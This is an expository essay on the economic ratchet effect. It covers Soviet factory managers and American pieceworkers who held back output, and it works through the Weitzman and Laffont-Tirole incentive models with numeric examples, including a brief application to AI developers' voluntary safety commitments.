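# The ratchet effect: why agents withhold performance, and whether it would affect AI safety commitments

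## The ratchet effect and where it was first seen

The ratchet effect occurs when people or firms perform below their capacity because performing well would bring harder demands later. Industrial sociologists described it among American pieceworkers in the 1930s, and it later became a standard topic in the study of Soviet central planning, which offers the simplest case. Suppose a Soviet factory has a production target of 100 units for the year, and its manager could produce 110 but delivers only 101.

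He stops at 101 because the planners will base next year's target on this year's figure, a practice known as "planning from the achieved level". Susan Linz explains in her encyclopedia article *Ratchet Effect* that planners estimated a factory's capacity from its past output, plus an allowance for rising productivity, and did not increase its materials to match when they raised its target. A manager who delivers 110 therefore starts the next year with a target of 110 or more, no better supplies and nothing in reserve. If he delivers 101, he keeps most of his slack in case a shipment is late or a machine breaks.

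In a hypothetical example, the manager earns a bonus of half a month's salary for meeting the target, plus 1 percent of a month's salary for each unit above it. Delivering 110 units instead of 101 earns him an extra 9 percent now. But if the target then rises to 110 and poor supplies hold output down to 105, he loses the 50 percent bonus, which he would have kept under a target of 101. If the chance of such a year is one in five, the expected loss is 10 percent, already more than the gain, and the higher target will still apply the year after.

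Economists call the planning office the principal, the party that sets targets and judges performance. The factory under its manager is the agent, the party whose performance is judged. The target is the level of performance that the principal demands in a given period. The manager knows that the factory could make 110 and the planners do not, so this fact is the agent's private information. If the planners knew it, they would demand 110 whatever he delivered, and he would gain nothing by stopping at 101.

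The case also depends on the planners being unable to bind themselves to leave the target at 100 for good. If they could, the manager would deliver 110 every year and collect the larger bonus. Economists use "commitment" to mean the principal's ability to bind itself not to use later what it learns now. The Soviet economist Liberman (1962), in *Improve Economic Management and Planning*, asked for something close to this when he proposed a stable profitability norm for each branch of industry. Such promises are hard to keep. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, described a bonus reform whose terms the authorities meant to fix for a five-year plan, but the instructions contained vague provisions for reassigning targets in extraordinary situations, and officials had tinkered with earlier schemes. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, model a regulator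 that cannot bind itself and give the more general reason that one administration cannot bind the next.

### Soviet managers

The classic account of these managers is Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Berliner, an American economist on Harvard's project on the Soviet social system, spent seven months among former Soviet citizens living in Germany as displaced persons. He drew on interviews with them and on published Soviet materials. His informants could talk freely because they had left the Soviet Union and were out of reach of its authorities, but this also meant they were not a random sample of Soviet managers.

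Managers took such care to reach 100 percent of the plan because of the bonus. By Berliner's figures, falling one percentage point short in monthly output cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Linz puts the bonus at 40 to 60 percent of monthly salary, with more for output above target. On either account, a manager who just missed the target lost a lot of money, so the cruder tactic of producing 95 percent of the plan to get an easier one was expensive.

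*The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) describes a rule under which a factory that met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years. Managers therefore had reason to exceed the plan by only a little or not at all. The paper cites Berliner for the effect's prominence in discussions of Soviet planning. Weitzman observed that even a slack target would not ordinarily tempt managers to overfulfil it "by a conspicuous margin". He also noted an exception when planners set a target far too high. The manager then has little hope of a bonus and may prefer to fail badly, because a very low figure this year could bring a lower target next year.

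Managers could also keep reported output down without leaving machines idle. According to Linz, they saved materials for later periods or traded them unofficially for cash and favours. They also produced extra output, left it out of their reports, and stored or sold it. A factory could therefore run close to capacity while its reported output stayed near 100, so a definition of the ratchet effect has to cover hiding information as well as withholding effort.

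The same practice discouraged factories from adopting better methods. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet state, wrote that when a factory proposed a technical improvement, the planners wrote the expected cost saving into its target and penalised the manager if he missed it. Cliff was arguing against the system, but he quoted complaints from inside it. One Soviet source called the bonus system "a method of rewarding technical stagnation", and the secretary of the Moscow regional party committee said that many managers were clinging to obsolete equipment.

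### Pieceworkers in American factories

The ratchet effect can also occur outside a planned economy. A generation before Berliner, Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, found the same conduct in American plants that paid piece rates, a fixed sum for each unit a worker produced. In one department of a large tyre plant, pieceworkers raised their earnings to as much as $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. From then on, the workers assumed the firm would pay at most $7 a day for the job and limited their output to match. One of them said they could do much more, "but we are careful not to". The firm is the principal and the workers are the agents. Cutting the rate has the same effect as raising a target, because workers must produce more pieces for the same pay.

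A woman who had held many kinds of job said the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity". *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) opens with both statements. They are anecdotes, and workers explaining their own slowness have some interest in giving a respectable reason. Still, the cut came after the tyre workers had shown management what they could do. A union rule can't explain the limit either, because Mathewson studied workers without unions.

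The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (1942) also attributed much of incentive pay's bad reputation among workers to past rate cutting. Workers had responded by limiting output, striking, and refusing to work alongside "pace-setters", colleagues whose speed the employer could use as a standard.

The sociologist Donald Roy studied a piecework machine shop as a participant observer among its workers and published the results in 1952 as "Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop". The group kept to a "bogey", a ceiling on output, and restricted production "day in and day out". Roy also recorded other kinds of restriction, including goldbricking, which is American slang for loafing. A ceiling that workers could exceed but chose not to fits the ratchet effect well. Loafing may have quite different causes, so the total amount of work that workers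 withhold is a poor measure of the ratchet effect in a shop.

Bhaskar cites both Mathewson and Roy in summarizing the workplace studies, and adds that workers held each other to low output and punished those who broke the norm. They had good reason to, because if one operator shows that a machine can produce 50% more, management learns something about what everyone who runs that machine could produce, and all of them may end up worse off.

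Workers also left output unreported. Laffont and Tirole repeat a colleague's story about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. The story is hearsay, but it closely matches what Linz reports about Soviet managers.

*When Piece Rates Work* describes an exception in Lancashire cotton spinning, where workers and firms negotiated fixed lists of piece rates and community standards enforced them. Firms did not cut the rates, and workers did not hold back effort. This one case cannot prove that the lists made the difference, because Lancashire was unusual in other ways, but it is what we would expect if workers elsewhere held back because they feared rate cuts.

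### What counts as a ratchet effect

The ratchet effect occurs when an agent holds back effort or information because good performance now brings harder terms later. According to Charness and colleagues, theory predicts it when the principal can observe neither the agent's effort nor the agent's ability, the two parties will deal with each other again and both gain from doing so, and they cannot sign a contract that binds them over the whole relationship.

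Economists use the term "ratchet principle" for the principal's practice of setting future targets partly from current performance. It is easily confused with "ratchet effect", and Linz uses the latter term for the planners' practice. But the practice can exist without agents withholding performance in response. A manager who retires in December faces the ratchet principle but has no reason of his own to hold back, because his successor will inherit the higher target. Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980) gives the best-known formal treatment of the practice.

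Knowing that today's performance will affect tomorrow's terms can also lead an agent to perform better. Laffont and Tirole contrast their own model, in which only the agent knows his ability, with one by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which neither side knows it and a competitive market rewards a worker's good record with higher pay later. Holmström's worker therefore tries to prove that he is efficient, while the agent in Laffont and Tirole's model may try to appear inefficient. An agent has this reason to withhold performance only if he expects that performing well would reveal his ability to the principal and leave him worse off.

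Weitzman distinguishes holding back output from bargaining over the plan. Before the planners set a target, a manager gains by persuading them that the factory can produce little, even if he will never face another plan. The ratchet effect concerns what he does after the target is set, when he holds back output to keep the next target down.

Public finance has a separate idea with the same name. In 1961 the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman argued that British public spending moves like a ratchet, rising in a crisis and not falling all the way back when the crisis ends. The historian Robert Higgs later used the idea to explain why governments find it hard to dismantle bureaucracies they created for an emergency. That ratchet is a pattern in the level of spending, and it doesn't require anyone to hide what they can do or perform below it. The Soviet planner's target may also rise and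 never fall, but the ratchet effect is the manager's response to that target, which can be seen in output that stays low.

Ordinary shirking resembles the ratchet effect but has a different motive. St John (2025), in *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade*, defines shirking as the worker "consuming leisure on the job". A shirker wants the leisure for its own sake, whereas an agent responding to the ratchet effect may get no pleasure from being idle. The two also differ in timing. According to Harrison (2004), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, the temptation to shirk or steal arises whenever a principal gives an order and advances the resources to carry it out. A single order is therefore enough for shirking, while the ratchet effect needs at least two periods. For example, a pieceworker who would gladly earn $12 today sits out part of the afternoon to protect the rate she will need next month.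 If the firm could guarantee that rate, she would no longer have this reason to slow down, but a shirker would still want the leisure.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people treat it as a target. A factory with a target in tonnes may make its goods needlessly heavy, which raises the reported figure but gives the planners less of what they wanted. The ratchet effect can occur even when the measure is perfectly good, and the problem is that the figure is too low. Weitzman's discussion separates the two by assuming that inputs and the mix of products are fixed, so managers cannot game the measure in this way but still have a reason to hold back output. Real factories could suffer from both problems.

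A harder case is a pieceworker who slows down in the afternoon only because he is tired. His output may match that of a colleague who is keeping to the bogey, and management may draw the same conclusion from both and leave the rate alone. But his slowdown is not a ratchet effect under the definition, because he would slow down just as much if the firm guaranteed the rate for life, whereas the colleague would speed up. Output records alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because they don't show how each man would respond to such a guarantee.

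Fatigue can also be part of a true ratchet effect. A worker who could keep up a fast pace for a day but not for months may hold back today because a single fast day would become the standard for every day after it. Fatigue is part of why that standard would be hard on her, but she is still holding back to avoid the standard. The woman in Mathewson's study who spoke of the worker's desire "to save and protect herself" may have meant something like this.

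For AI developers, the question arises under a non-regression rule, which lets a safety standard rise but not fall. A developer can make voluntary improvements, meaning safety measures beyond what any rule or its own published commitments require. The non-regression rule would then make a measure it chose freely this year a duty next year. The developer also knows better than any regulator which further measures it could bear, so it might have the same reason to hold back as the factory manager who delivers 101. Or it might hide nothing and hesitate only because it could not withdraw a measure that proved too burdensome, which would be a different problem with different remedies.

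## Weitzman's model: targets that follow past performance

A manager who stops at 101 units gives up some bonus this year to keep later targets down. Whether he gains depends on how strongly this year's output affects next year's target, and on how much he cares about later years. Weitzman's 1980 paper, *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, models a factory that faces this choice over many periods, with uncertain output and an explicit rule linking its performance to its next target. Weitzman concludes that the incentive effects can be analysed "in simple economic terms", as a simplified version of such a model shows.

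### What an extra unit is worth

Suppose the manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target and loses b for each unit below it. The planners then raise the next target by a share λ (the adjustment rate) of any excess, or lower it by the same share of any shortfall. If the target is 100, output is 110 and λ is 0.5, next year's target is 105. Everyone knows the rule in advance and the planners keep to it.

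Suppose b is 100 roubles and the manager makes one more unit this year without changing his output in any later year. He earns an extra 100 roubles this year. Next year's target is half a unit higher than it would have been, which costs him 50 roubles. Because he exceeds that higher target by less, the planners raise the following target by less. That target is only a quarter of a unit higher than it would have been, and he loses 25 roubles. Then he loses 12.50, then 6.25, and so on.

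These losses add up to 100 roubles, the same amount he gained. The bonus for an extra unit is like an interest-free loan, because the manager gets the money now and pays all of it back through higher targets. He gains only the use of the money in the meantime, so the bonus's value to him depends on his interest rate r, the rate at which he discounts later income. At 10 percent, next year's loss of 50 roubles counts as about 45 today and the following loss of 25 as about 21. All the losses together count as 83.33 roubles today, so the bonus is worth 16.67 roubles to him, or one sixth of its stated value.

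The same steps work for any adjustment rate. An extra unit raises the target by λ after one year, by λ(1 − λ) after two, by λ(1 − λ)² after three, and so on. Discounting these increases at rate r and adding them up gives λ/(r + λ), so the later losses cost the manager b·λ/(r + λ) in today's money. Subtracting this from the bonus gives

value of an extra unit = b − b·λ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ).

With r still at 10 percent, he keeps half the bonus if the adjustment rate is 0.1. If the adjustment rate is 1, this year's output becomes next year's target, which is the purest form of planning from the achieved level. He then keeps only one eleventh of the bonus.

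Uncertainty about output does not change this calculation if the manager cares only about his average earnings. An extra unit of output raises later targets by the same amount in a good year as in a bad one, so he can work out what it is worth without forecasting his luck.

How much he produces also depends on how much effort the extra units take. Suppose the effort of making the first unit above 100 is equivalent to losing 10 roubles, the second 20, the third 30 and so on, and that he makes every unit worth at least as much to him as the effort. If the target stays at 100 permanently, he makes ten extra units and delivers 110. With an adjustment rate of 0.1, an extra unit is worth 50 roubles to him, so he delivers 105. With an adjustment rate of 0.5, it is worth 16.67 roubles, so he delivers 101.

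The value of an extra unit is the same every year, so he also keeps delivering 101, and output doesn't spiral downwards. The target gradually rises from 100 towards 101, and from then on the planners see a factory that meets its plan almost exactly every year, with no evidence in the record that it could make 110.

### Impatience and larger bonuses

The share of the bonus that the manager keeps, r/(r + λ), rises with his interest rate:

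| Adjustment rate | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 20% |

An impatient manager holds back less because the bonus comes first and the harder targets come later. A manager who expects to leave also holds back less. With an interest rate of 10 percent and an adjustment rate of 0.5, a manager who is sure to stay keeps 17 percent of the bonus. If he instead has a one-in-five chance each year of moving to another job, and stops caring about the factory's targets once he goes, he keeps 43 percent.

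The time between revisions matters for the same reason. When revisions are frequent, the manager has little time to benefit from the bonus before the target catches up. An interest rate of 10 percent a year is only about 0.8 percent a month, so if planners revised the target every month by half of the excess, he would keep less than 2 percent of the bonus.

The planners can also offset the effect by raising b. At an adjustment rate of 0.5 and an interest rate of 10 percent, the manager keeps a sixth of the bonus, so a stated bonus of 600 roubles gives him the same incentive as 100 roubles under a fixed target, and he delivers 110 again. The planners pay 6,000 roubles in the first year instead of 1,000, but the target then rises to 105, 107.5 and so on, and the payments fall to 3,000, 1,500 and less. Discounted at 10 percent, all the payments add up to 11,000 roubles, the same as paying 1,000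 roubles every year for ever under a fixed target of 100.

So in this simple model the planners can cancel the ratchet effect at no extra cost if they discount the future at the same rate as the manager. But each unit lost to bad luck now costs the manager 600 roubles in the year it happens, and a cautious manager would want compensation for that risk. The manager also has to trust the planners to keep to the rule. Once they have paid the first 6,000 roubles, they would save money by moving the target straight to 110, and a manager who expects this will not produce 110.

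The simple version of the model leaves out the large fixed sum that Berliner's Soviet managers received for reaching the target. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) model a manager who gets such a sum plus a reward for overfulfilment. They find that he produces below his potential only under certain conditions, contrary to the conventional view. The fixed sum gives him a strong reason to reach this year's target, but also a reason to keep next year's within reach. The formula is therefore useful for estimating what an extra unit above target is worth, but it doesn't reliably predict what a manager will do when he is close to missing the target. Bain and colleagues also show that a manager's superiors can use the ratchet to get him to reveal how fast average capacity is growing.

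### The 1971 reform: choosing a target from a menu

In 1971 the Soviet authorities began introducing a bonus system, mandatory for every enterprise, that let each one choose its own target. Weitzman's 1976 paper analysed it mainly as a way to stop managers from understating their capacity when they bargained over the plan.

Weitzman objects to stopping this by abolishing targets and paying a fixed rate for whatever the factory produces, because planners need to know in advance roughly how much each factory will deliver to the others that depend on it. Too little of an intermediate good can be a disaster, and an unexpected surplus may be almost worthless. The reform therefore kept the target and changed how the bonus depended on it.

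The system had three stages. First, the planners gave the enterprise a tentative target, a tentative bonus fund for meeting it, and three coefficients, α, β and γ. The enterprise then chose its own target, and its planned fund was the tentative fund plus β for each unit the chosen target was above the tentative one, or minus β for each unit below. After production, the enterprise received the planned fund plus α for each unit it produced above its chosen target, or minus γ for each unit below.

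For this to work, the coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. If α were larger than β, the manager would earn more for a unit he hadn't promised than for one he had, so he would promise too little. If γ were smaller than β, he could gain by promising an absurdly large output, because the bonus for the promise would exceed the penalty for missing it. The published Soviet standards required α to be at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it. If β is 1, the smallest gaps these standards allow make α 0.7 and γ 1.3.

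Suppose the tentative target is 100 units, the tentative fund is 50,000 roubles, the coefficients are in thousands of roubles, and the manager knows that he can make exactly 110 units. He does best by truthfully choosing a target of 110, which gets him 50,000 plus 10,000, or 60,000 roubles. If he accepts the target of 100 and then delivers 110, he earns only 700 roubles for each of the ten extra units and gets 57,000. If he overstates what he can make and chooses 120, his planned fund is 70,000, but he loses 13,000 for falling ten units short and also gets 57,000.

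Usually the manager won't know exactly what he can make. Consider raising the chosen target by one unit. If output turns out high enough to reach it, he gains β − α, because he has promised a unit that he would otherwise have delivered as a surprise. If output falls short, he loses γ − β, because the penalty is larger than the addition to the planned fund. He should keep raising the target until the two possibilities balance, which happens when

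probability of meeting the target = (γ − β)/(γ − α).

With coefficients of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, this probability is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the manager picks the median of the outputs he thinks possible. If he thinks all outputs between 105 and 115 are equally likely, he chooses 110. The planners can make him more cautious by raising the penalty. With γ at 1.9, the probability rises to three quarters and he chooses 107.5. The planners can work out how likely the factory is to meet its plan without knowing anything about its capacity, since that likelihood depends only on coefficients they set.

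According to Weitzman, a manager who dislikes risk will choose a lower target than the formula implies, and one who can make up a shortfall by working harder may choose a higher one. If the extra effort costs him the equivalent of 1.1 for each unit recovered, he would rather work than pay a penalty of 1.3, so 1.1 replaces γ in the formula. He then chooses a target that ordinary effort would reach only one time in four, 112.5 in the example, and works harder to close any gap. Output never falls below the plan, which makes the target more useful to the planners.

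According to Weitzman, β should match the social value of a unit promised in advance, α the value of a unit that arrives unexpectedly, and γ the loss from falling one unit short of what was promised. For raw materials and basic intermediate goods, γ should probably be high, because a shortage spreads to many other factories. He saw no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set these coefficients.

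### Why the menu only eases the problem over time

The menu removes the reason to understate within one period because the manager takes the tentative target as given and can only lose by misstating what he can produce. But the tentative target still affects what he earns. If the planners had started him at 105 units with the same fund of 50,000 roubles, choosing and delivering 110 would have brought him 55,000 instead of 60,000. Each unit they add to the tentative target costs him β. If they base that target partly on his past performance, he has a reason to keep his performance low.

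An honest answer today can therefore still hurt him in the next round, and he now gives that answer twice, when he chooses the target and when he delivers. Weitzman acknowledges that the reform did not altogether eliminate the problem across periods, but writes that it made the problem "considerably less acute" because setting the terms for five years at a time greatly lengthened the lag between performance and the targets based on it. His remark about the lag is a judgement, not a derived result, because his formal analysis leaves out the later periods on the ground that the dynamic problem is "very messy".

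Weitzman's 1980 model gives a rough idea of how much the five-year lag could help. If a factory produces an extra unit in every year of a plan, the planners add half a unit to each year's target in the next plan. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, which compounds to 61 percent over five years, the manager then keeps 55 percent of the bonus, compared with 17 percent under annual revision.

But this depends on which years the planners look at. Suppose they base the next plan only on the final year of the current one. An extra unit in that year earns the manager a single bonus of 100 roubles, but it also adds half a unit to the target in each of the next five years, which costs him about 190 roubles in present value. He could then work at full capacity for four years, but would have even more reason to hold back in the fifth.

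Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, compared the old and new Soviet schemes in a two-period model where the planner does not know how productive the factory is. Under both schemes, a productive factory may choose an output that hides how much it can produce. They did not settle whether a factory gains less from hiding under the new scheme than under a plain bonus per unit. There is also little evidence of how the new scheme worked in practice. Five years after the reform began, Weitzman found its economic impact difficult to assess and mentioned sporadic reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or carrying out the procedure. Grigoriadis states in university lecture slides that letting enterprises raise their own plans did not work because planners then set higher targets, but a teaching summary is weak evidence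 of how a whole economy responded.

### The planner's fixed rule

In the 1980 model only the manager makes choices. The planner applies a known rule every year without considering what the factory's output reveals. Roland and Szafarz (1990) criticized the existing models for giving the planner a crude form of "adaptive expectations", in which the planner's estimate of capacity follows past results. They argued for a planner with rational expectations, who uses all the available information, including an understanding of how managers behave. Such a planner would know that a factory delivering 101 units under an adjustment rate of 0.5 may well be holding back, and would not treat 101 as its capacity.

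The fixed rule still helps show that revising targets need not be a mistake. According to Freixas and colleagues, Holmström's *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model* (1982) showed that revising targets under the new Soviet scheme is generally better than fixing them, despite the ratchet effect. The simple model suggests how. The factory makes 110 units and the planners' total cost is the same under either rule, though the bonus is 100 roubles with a fixed target and 600 with a revised one. But by the fourth year the revised target has reached 108.75, while the fixed target is still 100 and is a poor guide to what other factories can expect to receive. A target that could rise but never fall would be harsher, since one good year could burden a factory whose capacity later shrank.

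Holmström's result assumes that the planner commits in advance to a procedure for revising the targets. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner who can commit never does worse than one who can't, because he could always commit to what he would have done anyway. Yet they observe that central planners generally don't commit. Besides the difficulty of making such promises credible, they suggest that long-term schemes for many enterprises may cost too much to draw up. Planners may also learn about a factory from sources other than its output, such as inside information about how hard people work there, and a binding scheme would have to specify in advance how the target should respond to each such discovery. Without a binding scheme, the planner can use whatever the first year reveals, and the manager has to guess what that will be. Laffont and Tirole model this situation.

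## Laffont and Tirole's model: a regulator that cannot bind itself

Freixas and colleagues had already studied a planner who cannot commit to an incentive scheme, in a simpler model with two periods and two kinds of firm, able and weak. The planner knows how likely each kind is, but only the firm knows which kind it is. After seeing the first period's output, the planner sets new terms for the second.

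### Two kinds of firm

Suppose a unit of output is worth 125 roubles to society, but each rouble the planner pays out costs society 1.25 roubles because taxes distort the economy. The planner is then willing to pay up to 100 roubles for an extra unit, and we use this as the value of a unit below. The firm earns a bonus for each unit above a target. Making y units takes a weak firm effort equivalent to 5y² roubles. An able firm needs half as much effort for the same output.

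If the planner knew that the firm was weak, he would offer a bonus of 100 roubles for each unit above a target of 5. The firm would deliver 10 units and earn 500 roubles, just enough to cover its effort. If he knew that the firm was able, he would keep the bonus and raise the target to 10. The firm would deliver 20 units and earn 1,000 roubles, again just enough to cover its effort. But an able firm with the weak firm's target also delivers 20 units and earns 1,500 roubles. The extra 500 roubles is a rent, which is the amount an agent's private information lets it earn above the least it would accept. The firm loses this rent if the planner finds out that it is able.

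Now suppose the planner offers the weak firm's terms in the first period. An able firm that thinks only of this period delivers 20 units and is 500 roubles better off than if it had refused. If it delivers 10 units, as a weak firm would, it is only 250 better off, so imitation costs it 250 roubles now. If the planner then takes it for a weak firm, it earns the rent of 500 in the second period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rouble next period is worth 0.9 roubles today, so that rent is worth 450 today. This is more than the 250 the able firm gives up, so it imitates the weak one.

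The planner can make imitation more expensive by raising the first bonus, because the firm then gives up more for each unit it holds back. The cost of imitation rises with the square of the bonus, and reaches 450 roubles when the bonus is about 134 roubles (100 × √1.8). At that bonus or above, an able firm always reveals itself.

At lower bonuses, the outcome depends on how likely the firm is to be able. Suppose able and weak firms are equally common. If both deliver the same output in the first period, the planner can't tell them apart when he sets the second-period terms. He lowers the bonus to 94 roubles, because a smaller bonus leaves less rent to an able firm. That rent is then about 439 roubles, which is worth 395 today. An able firm compares the cost of imitating a weak one with this 395 and with the 450 it would gain if the planner were sure it was weak.

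| Cost of imitating now | First bonus in the example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 395 roubles | Below 126 roubles | Pooling: able firms always imitate |
| 395 to 450 roubles | 126 to 134 roubles | Partial separation: able firms sometimes imitate |
| Above 450 roubles | Above 134 roubles | Separation: able firms never imitate |

The planner can tell able firms from weak ones by their output under separation, but not under pooling, where both perform alike. Partial separation depends on the planner remaining unsure. At a bonus of 130 roubles, an able firm reveals itself about three times in four, so the planner treats low output as a fairly good but imperfect sign of weakness. He then sets terms that leave an able firm with exactly as much to gain from imitating a weak one as from revealing itself.

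Paying enough to separate the firms every time is not always worthwhile. In this example the planner does slightly better with a bonus of 130 roubles than with any bonus that always separates the firms or always pools them. That is also more than the best bonus for a single period, which is 94 roubles. Freixas and colleagues show that the best first-period bonus is never below the best single-period bonus, provided that imitation costs more when the bonus is higher. So even when a firm reveals itself, the planner may have had to pay extra to get it to do so.

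### Why similar firms are hardest to tell apart

The same calculation works for an able firm that is g times as productive as a weak one. If the value of output to the planner is s and the first bonus is b, the two amounts in the example become

rent next period = s²(g − 1)/20

cost of imitating now = b²(g − 1)²/(20g).

With a discount factor of δ, an able firm always reveals itself if the second amount is at least δ times the first, which simplifies to

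b/s ≥ √(δg/(g − 1)).

With δ at 0.9 and g at 2, the right-hand side is the 1.34 found above. If the able firm is only 10 percent more productive, g is 1.1 and the right-hand side is √9.9, or about 3.15. The planner would then have to offer about 315 roubles for units worth 100 to him.

Similar firms are hard to separate because the rent shrinks in proportion to the gap between them, while the amount the stronger firm loses by imitating the weaker one shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. A firm with a 10 percent advantage would earn a rent of only 50 roubles, a tenth of the earlier figure. But at a bonus of 100 roubles per unit, it can pass for a weak firm by delivering 10 units instead of 11. The eleventh unit would earn 100 roubles but take about 95 roubles' worth of effort, so the firm loses less than 5 roubles by not delivering it. The planner also gains less from telling the firms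 apart, since mistaking one for the other does little harm when they are similar.

Separation is easier if the second period matters little, because the ordinary one-period bonus is then enough. In the first example, this happens when δ is below about 0.44. The planner can also make separation easier by setting first-period terms so hard that a weak firm refuses them. An able firm can then imitate a weak one only by producing nothing, which is a much larger sacrifice. Freixas and colleagues find cases where this is the planner's best policy, even though he would want both kinds of firm to produce if there were only one period. They describe it as eliminating "lame ducks", and the weak firms bear the loss even though they were hiding nothing.

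### Why no scheme separates every firm

With only two kinds of firm, a large enough bonus will separate them. Laffont and Tirole show that this is no longer true when firms can have any level of efficiency within a range. In their model, a regulator needs a firm to carry out the same project in each of two periods, and its cost is

cost = inefficiency − effort.

The firm's inefficiency is the same in both periods, and only the firm knows it. The regulator observes the firm's cost, reimburses it and pays a further sum that may depend on that cost. A cost of $9 million might come from a firm with an inefficiency of $10 million that worked hard, or from a more efficient firm that worked less. After the first period, the regulator infers what it can about the firm's inefficiency and sets new terms, which the firm may refuse.

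Suppose that saving e million dollars takes effort equivalent to $e²/2 million. Saving $1 million is then optimal, because at that point saving another dollar would take a dollar's worth of effort. If the regulator knew that the firm's inefficiency was $10 million, he would demand a cost of $9 million and pay the firm $500,000 to cover its effort, leaving it no rent.

Suppose instead that the regulator does not know the firm's inefficiency, and in the first period lets the firm keep every dollar it saves. For that period alone, the firm would do best to bring its cost down to $9 million. If it lets the cost rise to $9.1 million, it looks like a firm whose inefficiency is $10.1 million. It loses $100,000 in payment but saves effort worth $95,000, a net loss of $5,000. In the second period, the regulator demands a cost of $9.1 million and pays $500,000 for effort the firm would make for $405,000.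 The firm's rent of $95,000 is worth $85,500 in the first period, which exceeds the $5,000 loss.

A smaller pretence gives the firm an even higher ratio of gain to loss. If the firm adds only $10,000 to its cost, it loses $50 now and gains about $9,000 in today's money later. The loss is second-order, meaning it shrinks with the square of the pretence, while the gain is first-order and shrinks only in proportion, so the gain is far larger than the loss however small the pretence.

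Laffont and Tirole prove that no payment scheme can prevent this, even one that pays more for low costs. Suppose a scheme led firms of different efficiency to choose different costs. Each firm's cost would then reveal its exact inefficiency, and the regulator would leave it no rent in the second period. A firm could still earn a later rent by imitating one that was slightly less efficient. To deter this, the scheme would have to make the firm's first-period profit from choosing its own cost exceed its profit from choosing the other firm's cost by at least the value of the later rent.

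But the firm could instead take a step of the same size in the other direction and imitate a slightly more efficient neighbour. Because the scheme is smooth at almost every point, this step would be about as profitable as the first. The regulator would then overestimate the firm's efficiency and offer terms it could not meet without a loss. The firm would refuse them and lose nothing, since it was going to earn nothing in the second period anyway. Any reward large enough to stop firms from looking slightly worse than they are will therefore tempt them to look slightly better, collect the reward and refuse the second-period terms.

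The proof depends on the firm's freedom to quit. If the firm had to stay, overstating its efficiency today would mean a loss tomorrow, which could offset the gain from understating it. Laffont and Tirole note that signalling models, in which people take costly actions to show their quality, have this balance and so allow full separation. They also cite work by Baron and Besanko in which separation is again possible when the firm has committed itself to stay and the regulator has promised to treat it fairly.

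The result does not depend on there being infinitely many kinds of firm. If there are 11 kinds, with inefficiencies from $10 million to $10.5 million in steps of $50,000, the same reasoning shows that separating them all requires the costs of neighbouring kinds to differ by at least $877,500. Costs would then span almost $9 million, although the firms' efficiency varies by only $500,000. Some firms would have to work absurdly hard, and others would have to waste money on purpose. As the steps get smaller, the span grows without limit.

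### One cost target for everyone

Since the regulator cannot separate every firm, he must decide how much pooling to accept. Laffont and Tirole find that when he is only slightly uncertain about the firm's efficiency, the best scheme must involve a great deal of pooling. Either almost all firms produce at the same cost, or the scheme is complicated and firms of widely different efficiency still choose the same cost. They could not prove that a single target for all firms is always best, but it is the best of the simple schemes. If there were only one period, the same regulator would separate every firm.

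For example, suppose the firm's cost before any savings is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 million to $10.2 million, and each dollar of public money costs society $1.25 to raise. The best single target is a cost of $9.12 million. The most efficient firm meets it by saving $880,000, while the least efficient has to save $1.08 million, more than the $1 million that would be best for society. Average savings are $980,000, the same as they would be if there were only one period.

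The ratchet effect therefore need not reduce average effort in this model. The regulator expects efficient firms to hold back effort and sets a target that makes inefficient ones work too hard. In the second period he no longer has a reason to pool them, so savings rise to $1 million at the most efficient firm and fall to $960,000 at the least efficient. An outsider who looked only at average cost would miss the problem. It would show up as firms of different ability reporting the same cost in the first period and different costs only in the second, when they have no later period to worry about.

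A regulator who expects to leave office soon has even less reason to pay for separation, because his successor will get the benefit. Laffont and Tirole mention this as a further reason to expect pooling when administrations change.

### What a binding promise would change

A regulator that could bind itself for both periods would offer the same contract twice. Laffont and Tirole prove this in the working-paper version of their article. They treat a contract with different terms in the two periods as a lottery between two one-period contracts, and show that a single contract without the lottery does better because uneven effort is wasteful. For example, a firm that saves $1.2 million in one year and $800,000 in the next needs effort worth $1.04 million over the two years. If it saves $1 million in each year, it needs effort worth only $1 million.

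If the regulator is bound to use the same contract in both periods, an efficient firm can reveal its efficiency without being punished for it. In the example with inefficiencies from $10 million to $10.2 million, the most efficient firm would earn a rent of $196,000 in each period. The regulator's promise is valuable only because, after seeing the firm's first-period cost, he would prefer to withhold the second $196,000, knowing he could still get the project done.

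This result differs from Holmström's finding that a planner who can commit generally does better to revise targets than to fix them, because Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm's efficiency never changes. A regulator who can commit can therefore settle all the terms at the start. If efficiency did change, fixed terms would become outdated. Laffont and Tirole report that in the opposite extreme, where the firm's efficiency is drawn anew each period, the best long-term contract achieves full efficiency from the second period on.

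When efficiency changes slightly between periods, today's performance reveals less about tomorrow's, which might weaken the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole found that separation becomes possible in this case, but it requires such extreme costs that the regulator still does better with the best single target.

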